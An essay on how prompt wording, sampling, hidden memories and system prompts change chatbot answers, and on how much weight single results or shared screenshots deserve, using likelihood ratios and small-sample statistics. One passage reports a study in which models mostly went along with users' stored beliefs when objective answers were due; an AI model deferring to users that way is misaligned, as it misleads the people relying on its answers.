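The most dramatic figures on prompt sensitivity are several years old. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, reported that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, then tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of reworded instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid instructions that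 ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Each task had roughly 200 wordings, though, so the most extreme pair was bound to produce very different rankings.

Mizrahi and colleagues scored many of these tasks by exact matching, which requires the model's output to be identical to the expected text. A model that wrote "The answer is B" could lose the point if the expected text was "B". If one wording led to fuller sentences than another, the scores would differ even though the model was equally capable of the task.

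Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring methods. These either extract an answer by fixed rules or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. They scored the results with these methods and also by having another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

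On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model graded the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of the four open models were also much more stable with model grading.

Scoring by probability is also sensitive to how the answers are worded. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models from scratch on the same material in English and in Spanish translation, then tested each in its own language. On one set of science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options, but the scores were nearly level when the models had to write out their answers. The benchmark's wording apparently matched one model's training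 text better than the other's. Scoring each option by the best of several phrasings reduced such gaps. Chatbot users rarely encounter this problem because they read what the model writes.

So the objection holds for many of the older headline numbers and for any test in which a program looks for one exact phrase. But results on individual questions still depend on the wording. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 versions gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy can still stay almost constant because a version's losses on some questions are offset by gains on others. The versions changed the instructions around a question, and rewording the question itself might have had a larger effect.

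Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for short answers of an exact length and had a program count the words, so scoring needed no judgement. They tested 100 tasks with three tries per wording. The table shows some results for 11 models, where N is the required number of words.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
| --- | --- |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
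| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

All five human annotators understood the first two instructions to mean the same thing, yet the success rates were 12 points apart. An earlier run of the first instruction had given 49.5%, so rerunning the same instruction can't explain the gap. The wording also affected the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under "Answer using exactly N words" but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Between those two instructions, 24% of model pairs switched order.

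The experiment found no consistent disadvantage for negative instructions. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain version, and an instruction containing "avoid" gave the best results when the task was to produce a particular data format. In a nine-model comparison, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction cut the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. People are unlikely to type some of these sentences, so the largest gaps probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording.

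### Small effects and large ones

Prompt sensitivity depends so much on the task that no single figure describes it. Even within Haase and colleagues' plastic-bottle experiment, the choice of prompt affected the originality of the ideas far more than their number.

Rewording a question usually has little effect when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether stored facts about a user distort a chatbot's answers. One part of their test checked whether models went along with a user's recorded beliefs when they should have answered objectively. The median model failed in about 98% of cases, which left very little room for rewording to change the result, and Pulipaka and colleagues report that failures were consistent when they reworded the queries.

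Averages can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Chataigner and colleagues found that controlled paraphrases changed nine models' accuracy on a test of social bias by less than 1.2% on average, relative to the original. The changes were bigger on particular subjects in MMLU. Switching between active and passive voice lowered one model's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while swapping synonyms raised its accuracy on econometrics by 5.6%. These were among the largest changes across many combinations of subject and paraphrase type, so both would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

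Some of the largest effects occur when models grade other models' work. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models several versions of each grading instruction, asking, for example, whether a response was "understandable" or whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When a model graded the same items repeatedly with an identical prompt, agreement was 0.89. Across different versions of the prompt, it fell to about 0.40 on average. People who graded with the same sets of instructions reached 0.80.

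"Easy to comprehend" is arguably a higher standard than "understandable", and annotators rated the equivalence of pairs of these instructions at an average of 76 out of 100. But the human graders faced the same differences in wording and were far more consistent. Agreement was generally better when the criteria were concrete, averaging 0.69 on whether answers were supported by the evidence provided.

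The baseline of 0.89 also depends on a temperature close to 0. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating an identical prompt gave agreement of only 0.39. For these judges, random sampling was about as disruptive as rewording the instructions. Someone who reworded a grading prompt once at a normal temperature and got a different verdict couldn't tell whether the rewording or the sampling had caused it.

Sensitivity to wording would worry people most in medical questions, but the evidence here is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that models usually tolerated synonyms but were more sensitive to changes in sentence structure. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a long-term smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose fluid in the lungs when the case was reordered. The example shows only one answer to each version, so it is itself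 an anecdote. The models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so these results are a poor basis for judging a current chatbot.

### Whether the strongest models are less sensitive

When the strongest models can answer a set of questions easily, their scores barely change with the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a required answer format. Across these conditions, GPT-5 scored 98.6% to 98.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.8% to 98.0%. The test did not reword the questions, and with about 98% of answers right, there were few errors for any change to affect. But many users also ask strong models ordinary questions that the models can answer easily.

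Romanou and colleagues tested more kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy that any version caused.

| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Qwen-32b | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
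| Llama3.1-8b | 0.0 points | 9.4 points |

Paraphrases hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 or the much weaker open models. GPT-5 was the most sensitive of the eight models tested, but the researchers had limited its reasoning, and it might do better with more. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may tidy up a question as it rewrites it, which would make the paraphrase easier than something a person would type. These results are also changes in average accuracy, which could hide many individual answers switching between right and wrong.

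Word-level changes lowered each model's score by between 6 and 10 points. A user who leaves out small words or runs two together may therefore get worse results than a careful one, even with a strong model.

Reasoning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. On GSM8K, reasoning raised the average share of questions that the models got right under every wording from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, it lowered that share from 51.6% to 40.6%, while accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3 points.

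Of these studies, the word-count experiment gives the best evidence that fairly recent leading models can still be sensitive to wording. It included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off. None of the studies tested models as new as GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Stronger models will probably answer a growing range of questions consistently regardless of wording, because they will get nearly all of them right. There is little reason to assume that wording has stopped mattering on tasks they still often fail.

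### Context that the user does not see

Suppose two colleagues want to know whether a developer can make an OpenAI model spend more effort on reasoning by changing a setting in the request. One asks ChatGPT, which answers no. The other asks it essentially the same question, and it answers yes and names the interface to use. The answers could differ because of random sampling, small differences in wording, or text in the model's context that neither colleague typed that day.

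A chatbot's full input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the company that runs the service. Many services let users add custom instructions about themselves and how they want the chatbot to respond. They may also store memories, which are notes from earlier conversations. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such a memory and typically insert the notes as text at the start of each new conversation. Starting a new conversation therefore removes the earlier messages from the input but may leave the notes.

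If the colleagues have different memories or custom instructions, their answers come from different distributions even when they type identical words. Repeating the question on one account will not reveal this, because every try includes the same hidden memories and instructions.

Hidden stored notes can strongly affect a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether 18 models let irrelevant memories influence their answers, such as by mentioning someone's school experiences in a reply about their health. They ran each query three times and counted it as a failure if this happened even once. The failure rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. When the researchers kept the queries but swapped in memories from other test cases, failures became 2 to 12 times less common. They had searched for combinations of memory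 and query that cause failures, so the rates aren't estimates of how often failures happen in everyday use.

System prompts can have a similar effect, including on the widely shared car wash question. The service may also send two requests to different models, which is called routing. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues left commercial models out of their main experiment partly because the services reportedly added hidden text to prompts or rerouted them.

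Answers can also change over time because a company can update a model, its system prompt or the software that runs it without changing the name users see. Researchers who run models themselves also have to watch for software changes. Faghih and colleagues left LLaMA-3.1 8B out of their rerun on GSM8K because its original answers came from a different version of the software, so they couldn't have attributed any changes to chance alone.

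The two colleagues could narrow down the cause by swapping their exact wordings and each asking both versions several times. If the answers changed with the wording in the same way on both accounts, prompt sensitivity would be the likely explanation. If each account kept giving its own answer to both wordings, the hidden context would be a more likely cause, and they could turn off memory and custom instructions and try again. They could not control the system prompt or the routing.

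Published experiments often avoid part of this problem by sending requests directly to a model through a developer interface. Zhan and colleagues did so and supplied no system prompt of their own. This makes the comparison between wordings cleaner, but the success rates may differ in a chat app that gives the same model a long system prompt and a page of notes about the user.

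## How far one result should change a belief

Random sampling, wording and hidden context can all change a model's answer, so almost any single result is possible at almost any success rate. How much one result should change a belief depends on how much more probable that result is at some success rates than at others.

### One pass and one fail

A tester gives models A and B the same prompt once each. A passes and B fails. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only three possibilities for the models' success rates on this prompt. The table gives the probability of each outcome under each possibility, assuming the two tries are independent.

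| Outcome | A 80%, B 60% | Both 70% | A 60%, B 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passes, B fails | 32% | 21% | 12% |
| A fails, B passes | 12% | 21% | 32% |
| Both pass | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Both fail | 8% | 9% | 8% |

The tester saw the outcome in the top row. Its probability is 32% if A is the better model (0.8 × 0.4) and 12% if B is (0.6 × 0.2). Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is how many times more probable the outcome is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If the second hypothesis is instead that both models are at 70%, the ratio is only 1.5. The statistician Richard Royall counted a ratio of 8 as strong evidence and 32 as very strong.

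A likelihood ratio doesn't give the probability that A is better, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents it in a form that compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

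The last fraction is the prior odds, or how many times more probable H₁ was than H₂ before the evidence. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the tester started with even odds on which model was better, the new odds are 2.7 to 1 for A, a probability of about 73%. If earlier tests had made her think B was four times as likely as A to be better, the same result would raise A's probability from 20% to 40%, and B would still be more likely to be the better model.

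Allowing for a tie weakens the conclusion. If she started by giving all three possibilities the same probability, she should now put 49% on A being better, 32% on the models being equal and 18% on B being better.

A disagreement between two models on a single try is almost no evidence that they differ. Two identical models that each pass 70% of the time get different results in 42% of single-try comparisons, and models at 80% and 60% do so in 44%. When the results differ, the only informative part is which model passed. When both models pass or both fail, the tester learns nothing about which one is better, because each of those outcomes has the same probability in both outer columns.

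Grading mistakes weaken the evidence further. If the tester misjudges one in ten of each model's answers, the ratio of 2.7 falls to about 2.1.

Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent, so a second such contrast in A's favour would raise the ratio to 7.1 and a third would raise it to 19. Starting from even odds, A's probability would be 88% after the second contrast and 95% after the third. All these figures assume that the tester would have reported the outcome whichever way it went, which may not be true of an example that has spread online.

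### Strong evidence for an improbable hypothesis

A likelihood ratio can be very large and still leave a hypothesis improbable. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental programme that screened blood for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The paper estimates that a healthy baby had a 1 in 14,000 chance of testing positive and that a baby with the disorder would almost certainly test positive, so the likelihood ratio was about 14,000. But only about 1 baby in 250,000 had the disorder, so the probability that Casey had it was still 5.3%.

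Likelihood ratios themselves also face an objection, which Royall discussed in a 1997 book and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) takes up. Someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. This is 52 times more probable if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds than if it is normal. Whatever card comes up, a trick deck containing only that card would make the draw 52 times more probable than a normal deck would. Royall replied that the card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal one, but that evidence and belief are different things.

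The card shouldn't worry anyone, given the prior odds. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a trick deck before the draw, spread evenly over the 52 possible kinds. The draw rules out 51 of them and makes the remaining one 52 times more probable relative to a normal deck. These effects cancel, so the chance of a trick deck is still 1%.

People can easily make the trick-deck mistake with chatbots. If A passes a prompt and B fails it, the hypothesis that best fits the result is that A always passes that prompt and B always fails it. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 100%, about three times the 32% it has if A passes 80% of the time and B passes 60%. Whether to take the extreme hypothesis seriously depends on how plausible it was before the test, and a tester who thought of it only after reading the answers may never have considered that.

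### When one try says a lot

The case for treating a single try as weak evidence about a model's usual behaviour rests on three premises:

1. The model's answers to the prompt vary from one try to the next.
2. The rival hypotheses make the observed answer about equally probable.
3. The wording that the tester used is one of many that people might use.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because that premise is equivalent to a likelihood ratio close to 1. The other two are common reasons why it holds, and all three have exceptions.

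Some prompts get nearly the same answer every time. When asked for a random number, one small model answered 42 in all 30 tries. If a tester knew that a model gave the same verdict on a prompt at least 95% of the time, but not which verdict, one try would favour the verdict she saw as the usual one by at least 19 to 1.

Prompts that get consistent results may be quite common. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the same wordings of TruthfulQA questions, two of Qwen-3 8B's answers to a wording received different grades only 6.6% of the time. A single try would therefore have shown the model's more common grade for that wording at least 93% of the time. One answer doesn't show whether a prompt gets consistent results, but a few repeats would give some indication.

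**Answers that are nearly impossible under one hypothesis.** Suppose a model proves a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and a proof-checking program verifies every step. This would be almost impossible if the model were incapable of original mathematics, so one proof is enough to reject that hypothesis, even after a thousand failed attempts. The proof might still have another explanation, such as a person supplying the main idea. It is also little evidence of the model's success rate, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will eventually produce a proof if somebody keeps running it.

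More ordinary prompts also differ in how much one result shows, though less dramatically. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. If a model that knows the material gets it right 95% of the time, a correct choice favours knowledge over guessing by only 3.8 to 1. Asking for the exact product of two six-digit numbers is a much better test of whether a model can multiply, because a lucky guess is so unlikely.

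Writing style can also make a single answer very informative about which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model to identify which model wrote an answer. On answers not used in training, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

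If the classifier's mistakes fell evenly on the four wrong models, it would name each about 0.7% of the time. It would then be about 130 times as likely to answer "Claude" for a text by Claude as for a text by GPT-4o. The tester in the 80/60 example would need five contrasts in a row favouring A to reach the same ratio. Given only the first token of an answer, the classifier still named the right model about half the time. By the same reasoning, that is a ratio of about 4, which is more than the tester got from a complete pass and a complete fail.

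Much of the signal was in the choice of words. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words of each answer. It also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the text, so the content must have been distinctive too. A later paper, *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), cites similar findings from research on identifying who wrote a text.

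However, an answer can be strong evidence of which model wrote it but weak evidence of that model's settings. The classifier was less accurate at telling apart four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, naming the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was worse still at telling which of five temperatures a small Llama model had used, with 37.9% accuracy against 20% for guessing. A person reading one answer also might not do as well as a classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model. The five chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier or harder to tell apart.

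**Claims about one wording.** Other wordings don't matter to a developer whose program always sends the same prompt, and they matter little on questions that a model answers correctly however people phrase them. In other cases, repeating one prompt shows less about the model, because its answers may change with the wording.

In an extreme version of the example, A always passes 80% of the wordings of a question and always fails the rest, while B always passes 60% and fails the rest, and the wordings A passes are unrelated to the ones B passes. The tester picks a wording at random and runs it ten times on each model. A passes all ten and B fails all ten. The ratio in favour of A being better across wordings is still 2.7, the same as after one run on each model, because the other nine runs only repeat the first. The ratios don't multiply because the runs aren't independent. Real models are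 less extreme, but the more stable a model's answers to each wording are, the less a tester learns about the question by repeating one wording.

### "Never", "sometimes" and "usually"

If the grading is right, a single success refutes the claim that a model never succeeds, just as a single failure refutes the claim that it always does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the limiting case of Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis gives the observed outcome a probability of zero, its new probability is zero, however plausible it was before.

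Claims about what a model usually does are much harder to settle. Suppose a tester starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the model succeeds more than half the time is then 50%. It rises to 75% after one success, and to 94% after three successes in three tries.

Caswell's ketchup test was enough to show that ChatGPT sometimes invents a meaning for a made-up phrase and that Claude sometimes declines to. It was weak support for her advice about which chatbot to trust, because that depends on what each one usually does.

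In conversation, people often say "never" or "can't" when they mean "usually doesn't". Someone who says a chatbot can't do long division may have watched it fail most of the time. A screenshot of one correct answer refutes the literal statement but is only weak evidence against the claim that the chatbot usually fails.

A surprising result can still be strong evidence against a nearly absolute claim. If a company's model is supposed to succeed 99% of the time on some prompt, it should fail once in a hundred tries. If the true rate is 60%, it should fail 40 times in a hundred. One failure therefore favours the lower rate by 40 to 1, whereas one success favours the higher rate by only 1.65 to 1. A user who gets a bad answer on her first try has reason to doubt the 99% figure, if 60% was a serious possibility and her prompt was a fair example of what the figure covers.

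A run of failures cannot refute the claim that a model sometimes succeeds. After ten failures in a row, it may still succeed on the eleventh try. Repeated failures can only put an upper limit on how often the model is likely to succeed, just as repeated successes can only limit how often it is likely to fail.

### What a clean record rules out

An unreliable model can get through ten tries without a failure. If a model's failure rate is r and the tries are independent, the probability of no failures in n tries is (1 − r)ⁿ. A model that fails 10% of the time therefore has a 35% chance of getting through ten tries without a failure. The chance is 11% at a failure rate of 20% and about 5% at a failure rate of 26%.

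Statisticians often use 5% as a cut-off. They take the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time and treat it as the upper limit compatible with the data. Finding that limit means solving:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A shortcut works for large n. Taking natural logarithms of the equation on the left gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so nr is about 3 and r is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in a 1983 article about what can be concluded when nothing has gone wrong.

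| Clean tries | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut for samples of more than 30. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from surgical damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on single studies like these.

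Statistical software may give a slightly higher limit than the formula. As GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A rate can't fall below zero, so with no failures only the upper end matters, and the interval has 97.5% confidence. Using 2.5% instead of 5% in the formula raises the limit for ten clean tries from 26% to 31%.

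A limit of 26% doesn't mean the model probably fails about a quarter of the time. The rule of three also ignores everything the tester knew beforehand, which is Winkler and colleagues' main objection to it. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which an established dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The rule puts the limit for the new dye at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead first assumed that the new dye was probably about as safe as the old one. After the 167 patients, they could be 95% sure its risk was below 0.11%.

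The objection applies to chatbots too. If a tester's earlier experience with similar prompts is equivalent to about one failure in 20 tries, ten more tries without a failure should leave her 95% sure that the failure rate is below about 10%. If she starts by treating all failure rates as equally probable, the limit is 24%, close to the 26% from the formula. The lower figure is better if her earlier experience is relevant. But for a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task, she may have little relevant experience, and then the formula is safer.

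If all ten tries used one wording, the limit applies only to that wording. A limit for the question in general would require ten wordings chosen at random from the ones people use.

### Why small samples seem more convincing than they are

Most people's intuitions about small samples are poor, and training in statistics doesn't reliably correct them. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman handed out a questionnaire at two psychology meetings, one of them for mathematical psychologists. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Respondents had to estimate how likely it was that, if the researcher tested ten more people, the results from those ten alone would be significant.

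The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate was about 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. With half as many people, an effect of the size first observed would fall very close to the threshold for significance, so whether the result was significant would depend on chance.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect a small sample to resemble the population it came from, as if the law of large numbers applied to small numbers too. In one of their examples, a psychologist is testing which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five infants choose the same toy. Many psychologists would feel some confidence in that result, but if infants had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur three times in eight. The same calculation applies when someone compares two equally good chatbots on five prompts and one gives the better answer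 to four of them.

The respondents were also too quick to explain differences between samples. In another question, a student had found a surprising effect in 40 animals, then repeated the experiment with 20 more. The effect was in the same direction but no longer significant. The most common recommendation, chosen by 30 of 77 respondents, was that the student look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. Tversky and Kahneman call this search "an exercise in explaining noise", because chance could easily have produced the difference.

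If a rerun of a chatbot comparison fails to reproduce the original result, that doesn't mean the first report was wrong. Suppose A succeeded and B failed the first time, and their true success rates are 80% and 60%. On a second try of each, A will succeed and B will fail only 32% of the time. They will tie 56% of the time, and B will win the other 12%. The rerun will therefore fail to reproduce the original result 68% of the time, even though A is better.

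Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that the people at their two meetings were representative, and some of their questions depended on technical conventions in psychology. But Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same bias in simpler experiments, with incentives, in which people judged the likely results of coin flips. Participants overestimated how often short sequences would be evenly split between heads and tails, and underestimated how likely large samples were to come out close to the expected proportion. If people think about chatbots in the same way, they will trust a few memorable answers too much and a test with thousands of questions too little.

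Experience may not correct the bias. Tversky and Kahneman argued that researchers rarely notice chance variation because they can nearly always find another cause for an unexpected result. Chatbot users can choose from many real causes, such as a model update or a stored memory. If a chatbot answers well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, a user can easily settle on one of these without checking whether the same prompt, sent several times on Tuesday, would sometimes get an answer as good as Monday's.

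## Why a shared example weighs less than one drawn at random

The likelihood ratios so far assume that the reader would have learned the result whichever way it went. This is true for people who run a prompt themselves but rarely for those who see examples on social media, because users post the answers they find funny, alarming or impressive and leave out the dull ones. The weight of a post depends on how likely the reader was to see such a post, which can be very different from how likely the model was to give that answer.

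### Rare answers from a popular chatbot

Suppose a chatbot gives an absurd answer either once in ten answers or once in a million, and we don't know which. A user who sends a single prompt and gets an absurd answer has very strong evidence for the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 100,000.

A stranger's post of an absurd answer is much weaker evidence, because the stranger is one of a great many users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At that volume, an absurd answer that occurs once in a million prompts would appear about 2,500 times a day. If one in a hundred of the people who got it posted it, there would be 25 new posts every day. If it occurred once in ten prompts, there would be 2.5 million. Somebody is practically certain to post an example at either rate, so the existence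 of a post has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The figure of 2,500 is probably too low by now. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

A reader could easily tell the two rates apart by counting posts, or from her own chats, where a fault in one answer out of ten would soon turn up. But people seldom count posts, and a feed mostly contains posts that other users passed on.

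The calculation also depends on how many people sent prompts that could have produced the answer. If only 1,000 people a day send a particular kind of prompt, a one-in-a-million failure on it will occur about once every three years, so a screenshot in the first week would be good evidence that the rate is higher. Readers usually have to guess how many such prompts were sent.

### One tester and ten prompts

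Selection can be just as strong with a single tester. Suppose she already prefers model A. She tries ten prompts once each on A and B, looks for one that A passes and B fails, and posts it. The models are in fact identical, and each passes 70% of the time. On any one prompt, the chance of a contrast in A's favour is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The chance of at least one in ten prompts is:

$$1-(1-0.21)^{10} = 1-0.79^{10} \approx 0.905$$

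So about 90% of the time, she will have something to post. In about nine out of ten of those cases, she could instead have posted a contrast in B's favour.

The next table repeats the calculation for the three possibilities used earlier for one pass and one fail.

| Chance of a contrast favouring A | A 80%, B 60% | Both 70% | A 60%, B 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On one prompt | 32% | 21% | 12% |
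| On at least one of ten prompts | 97.9% | 90.5% | 72.1% |

If a tester tries one prompt and reports the result whatever it is, that result favours A being better, rather than B, by 2.7 to 1. If the tester reports only the best of ten prompts, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1, which would move a reader from even odds to about 58% confidence that A is better. With the best of thirty, the ratio would be 1.02 to 1.

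Most of this loss comes from the tester's preference for A. If she had no favourite and posted one contrast picked at random from all those she found, the ratio would still be 2.7, because any given contrast is more likely to favour the better model. Readers would still learn almost nothing from her post about how often the two models differ, since ten prompts nearly always produce at least one contrast. A reader who sees only the post usually can't tell which kind of tester wrote it.

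### Regenerating until something happens

Most chat apps let a user discard an answer and draw another from the same prompt. Suppose a user wants a bizarre answer and is willing to try up to 20 times. If the model gives such an answer 5% of the time, he has a 64% chance of getting at least one. If it does so 50% of the time, he is almost certain to get one. His screenshot of a bizarre answer therefore favours the 50% rate over the 5% rate by less than 1.6 to 1, whereas a bizarre answer from a single random try would favour it by 10 to 1. If he were willing to keep trying until he got one, the ratio would be exactly 1, because any rate above zero produces the answer eventually.

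The screenshot effectively reflects pass@20, the chance of at least one hit in 20 tries, but it looks like the result of a single try. A company that picks the best of 20 answers for a product demonstration gives the same false impression in its own favour.

Rewording a prompt until it produces something striking is harder to detect. A user might try eight wordings of an easy question and post the only one that makes the model fail. Others who run it may see the model fail repeatedly and conclude that it can't answer the question, although it handles the other seven wordings well.

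### Filtered evidence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point with a coin in his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007, reprinted on Read the Sequences). The coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased toward heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

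Some possible rules show how wide the range is.

| The speaker's rule | Probability of a heads-biased coin |
| --- | --- |
| Choose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and report them whatever they are | 89% |
| Report three of the heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

The announcement is true under each rule, but its weight as evidence differs. Under the first rule, each head doubles the odds, so three heads make them 8 to 1 in favor of a heads-biased coin. Under the second, the announcement is weak evidence because either coin will usually produce at least three heads in ten flips. Under the last, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails, so the odds become 16 to 1 against a heads-biased coin.

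The listener has to reason from the speaker's choice to report the flips, as well as from the flips themselves. In Yudkowsky's words, "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself". The underlying rule is what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, which is that a belief should take into account everything the person knows. Yudkowsky attributes a Bayesian version to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Someone looking at a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake also knows that somebody decided to post it, so she ignores part of her evidence if she reasons from the mistake alone.

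Yudkowsky also warns against using selective sharing as an excuse to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. A model's best answer can still be impressive, even though enthusiasts may have shared it for partisan reasons. If a weak model would produce that answer once in a trillion tries, getting it within a billion tries is still surprising.

He is fairly optimistic about disputes between two clever advocates, as in a court, because one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. This works less well for comparing chatbots. Fans of A and fans of B can each post the contrast that most favors their model, and can usually find one even if the models are equally good, but neither side has much reason to post the ties.

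### Faked and trimmed screenshots

All of this assumes that the posted answer was real. In May 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are language-model summaries at the top of search results. Screenshots of ridiculous ones spread within days.

Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, its blog post about the episode, that "a very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. Some appeared to show dangerous advice about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy, but Google said those overviews never existed. The company admitted that other errors were real. One overview recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, an idea taken from a discussion forum. Another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" by relying on a satirical article that a geological software company had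 republished.

Google wrote that practically nobody had asked the rocks question before the screenshots spread, so the error can't have been one bad answer among millions of good ones to the same query. The search engine probably gave that answer quite reliably at the time. But the example is still a poor guide to ordinary searches, because people seem to have gone looking for odd queries that would make the system fail.

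Google also reported that it found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure leaves out answers that were wrong but not harmful or obscene, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong, and Google had an interest in making the problem look small. Mistakes also continued after the episode, and SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* later described users getting false definitions.

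Google encouraged people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. This was sensible at first, but it became less useful as Google removed bad answers and changed its systems, so a normal result a week later wouldn't prove that the screenshot was fake. Companies have good reason to fix embarrassing examples first. Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, passes on hearsay that AI companies call faults whose main risk is an embarrassing picture "screenshot attacks". If companies do fix these faults first, a famous prompt may soon become one of the least typical prompts to test.

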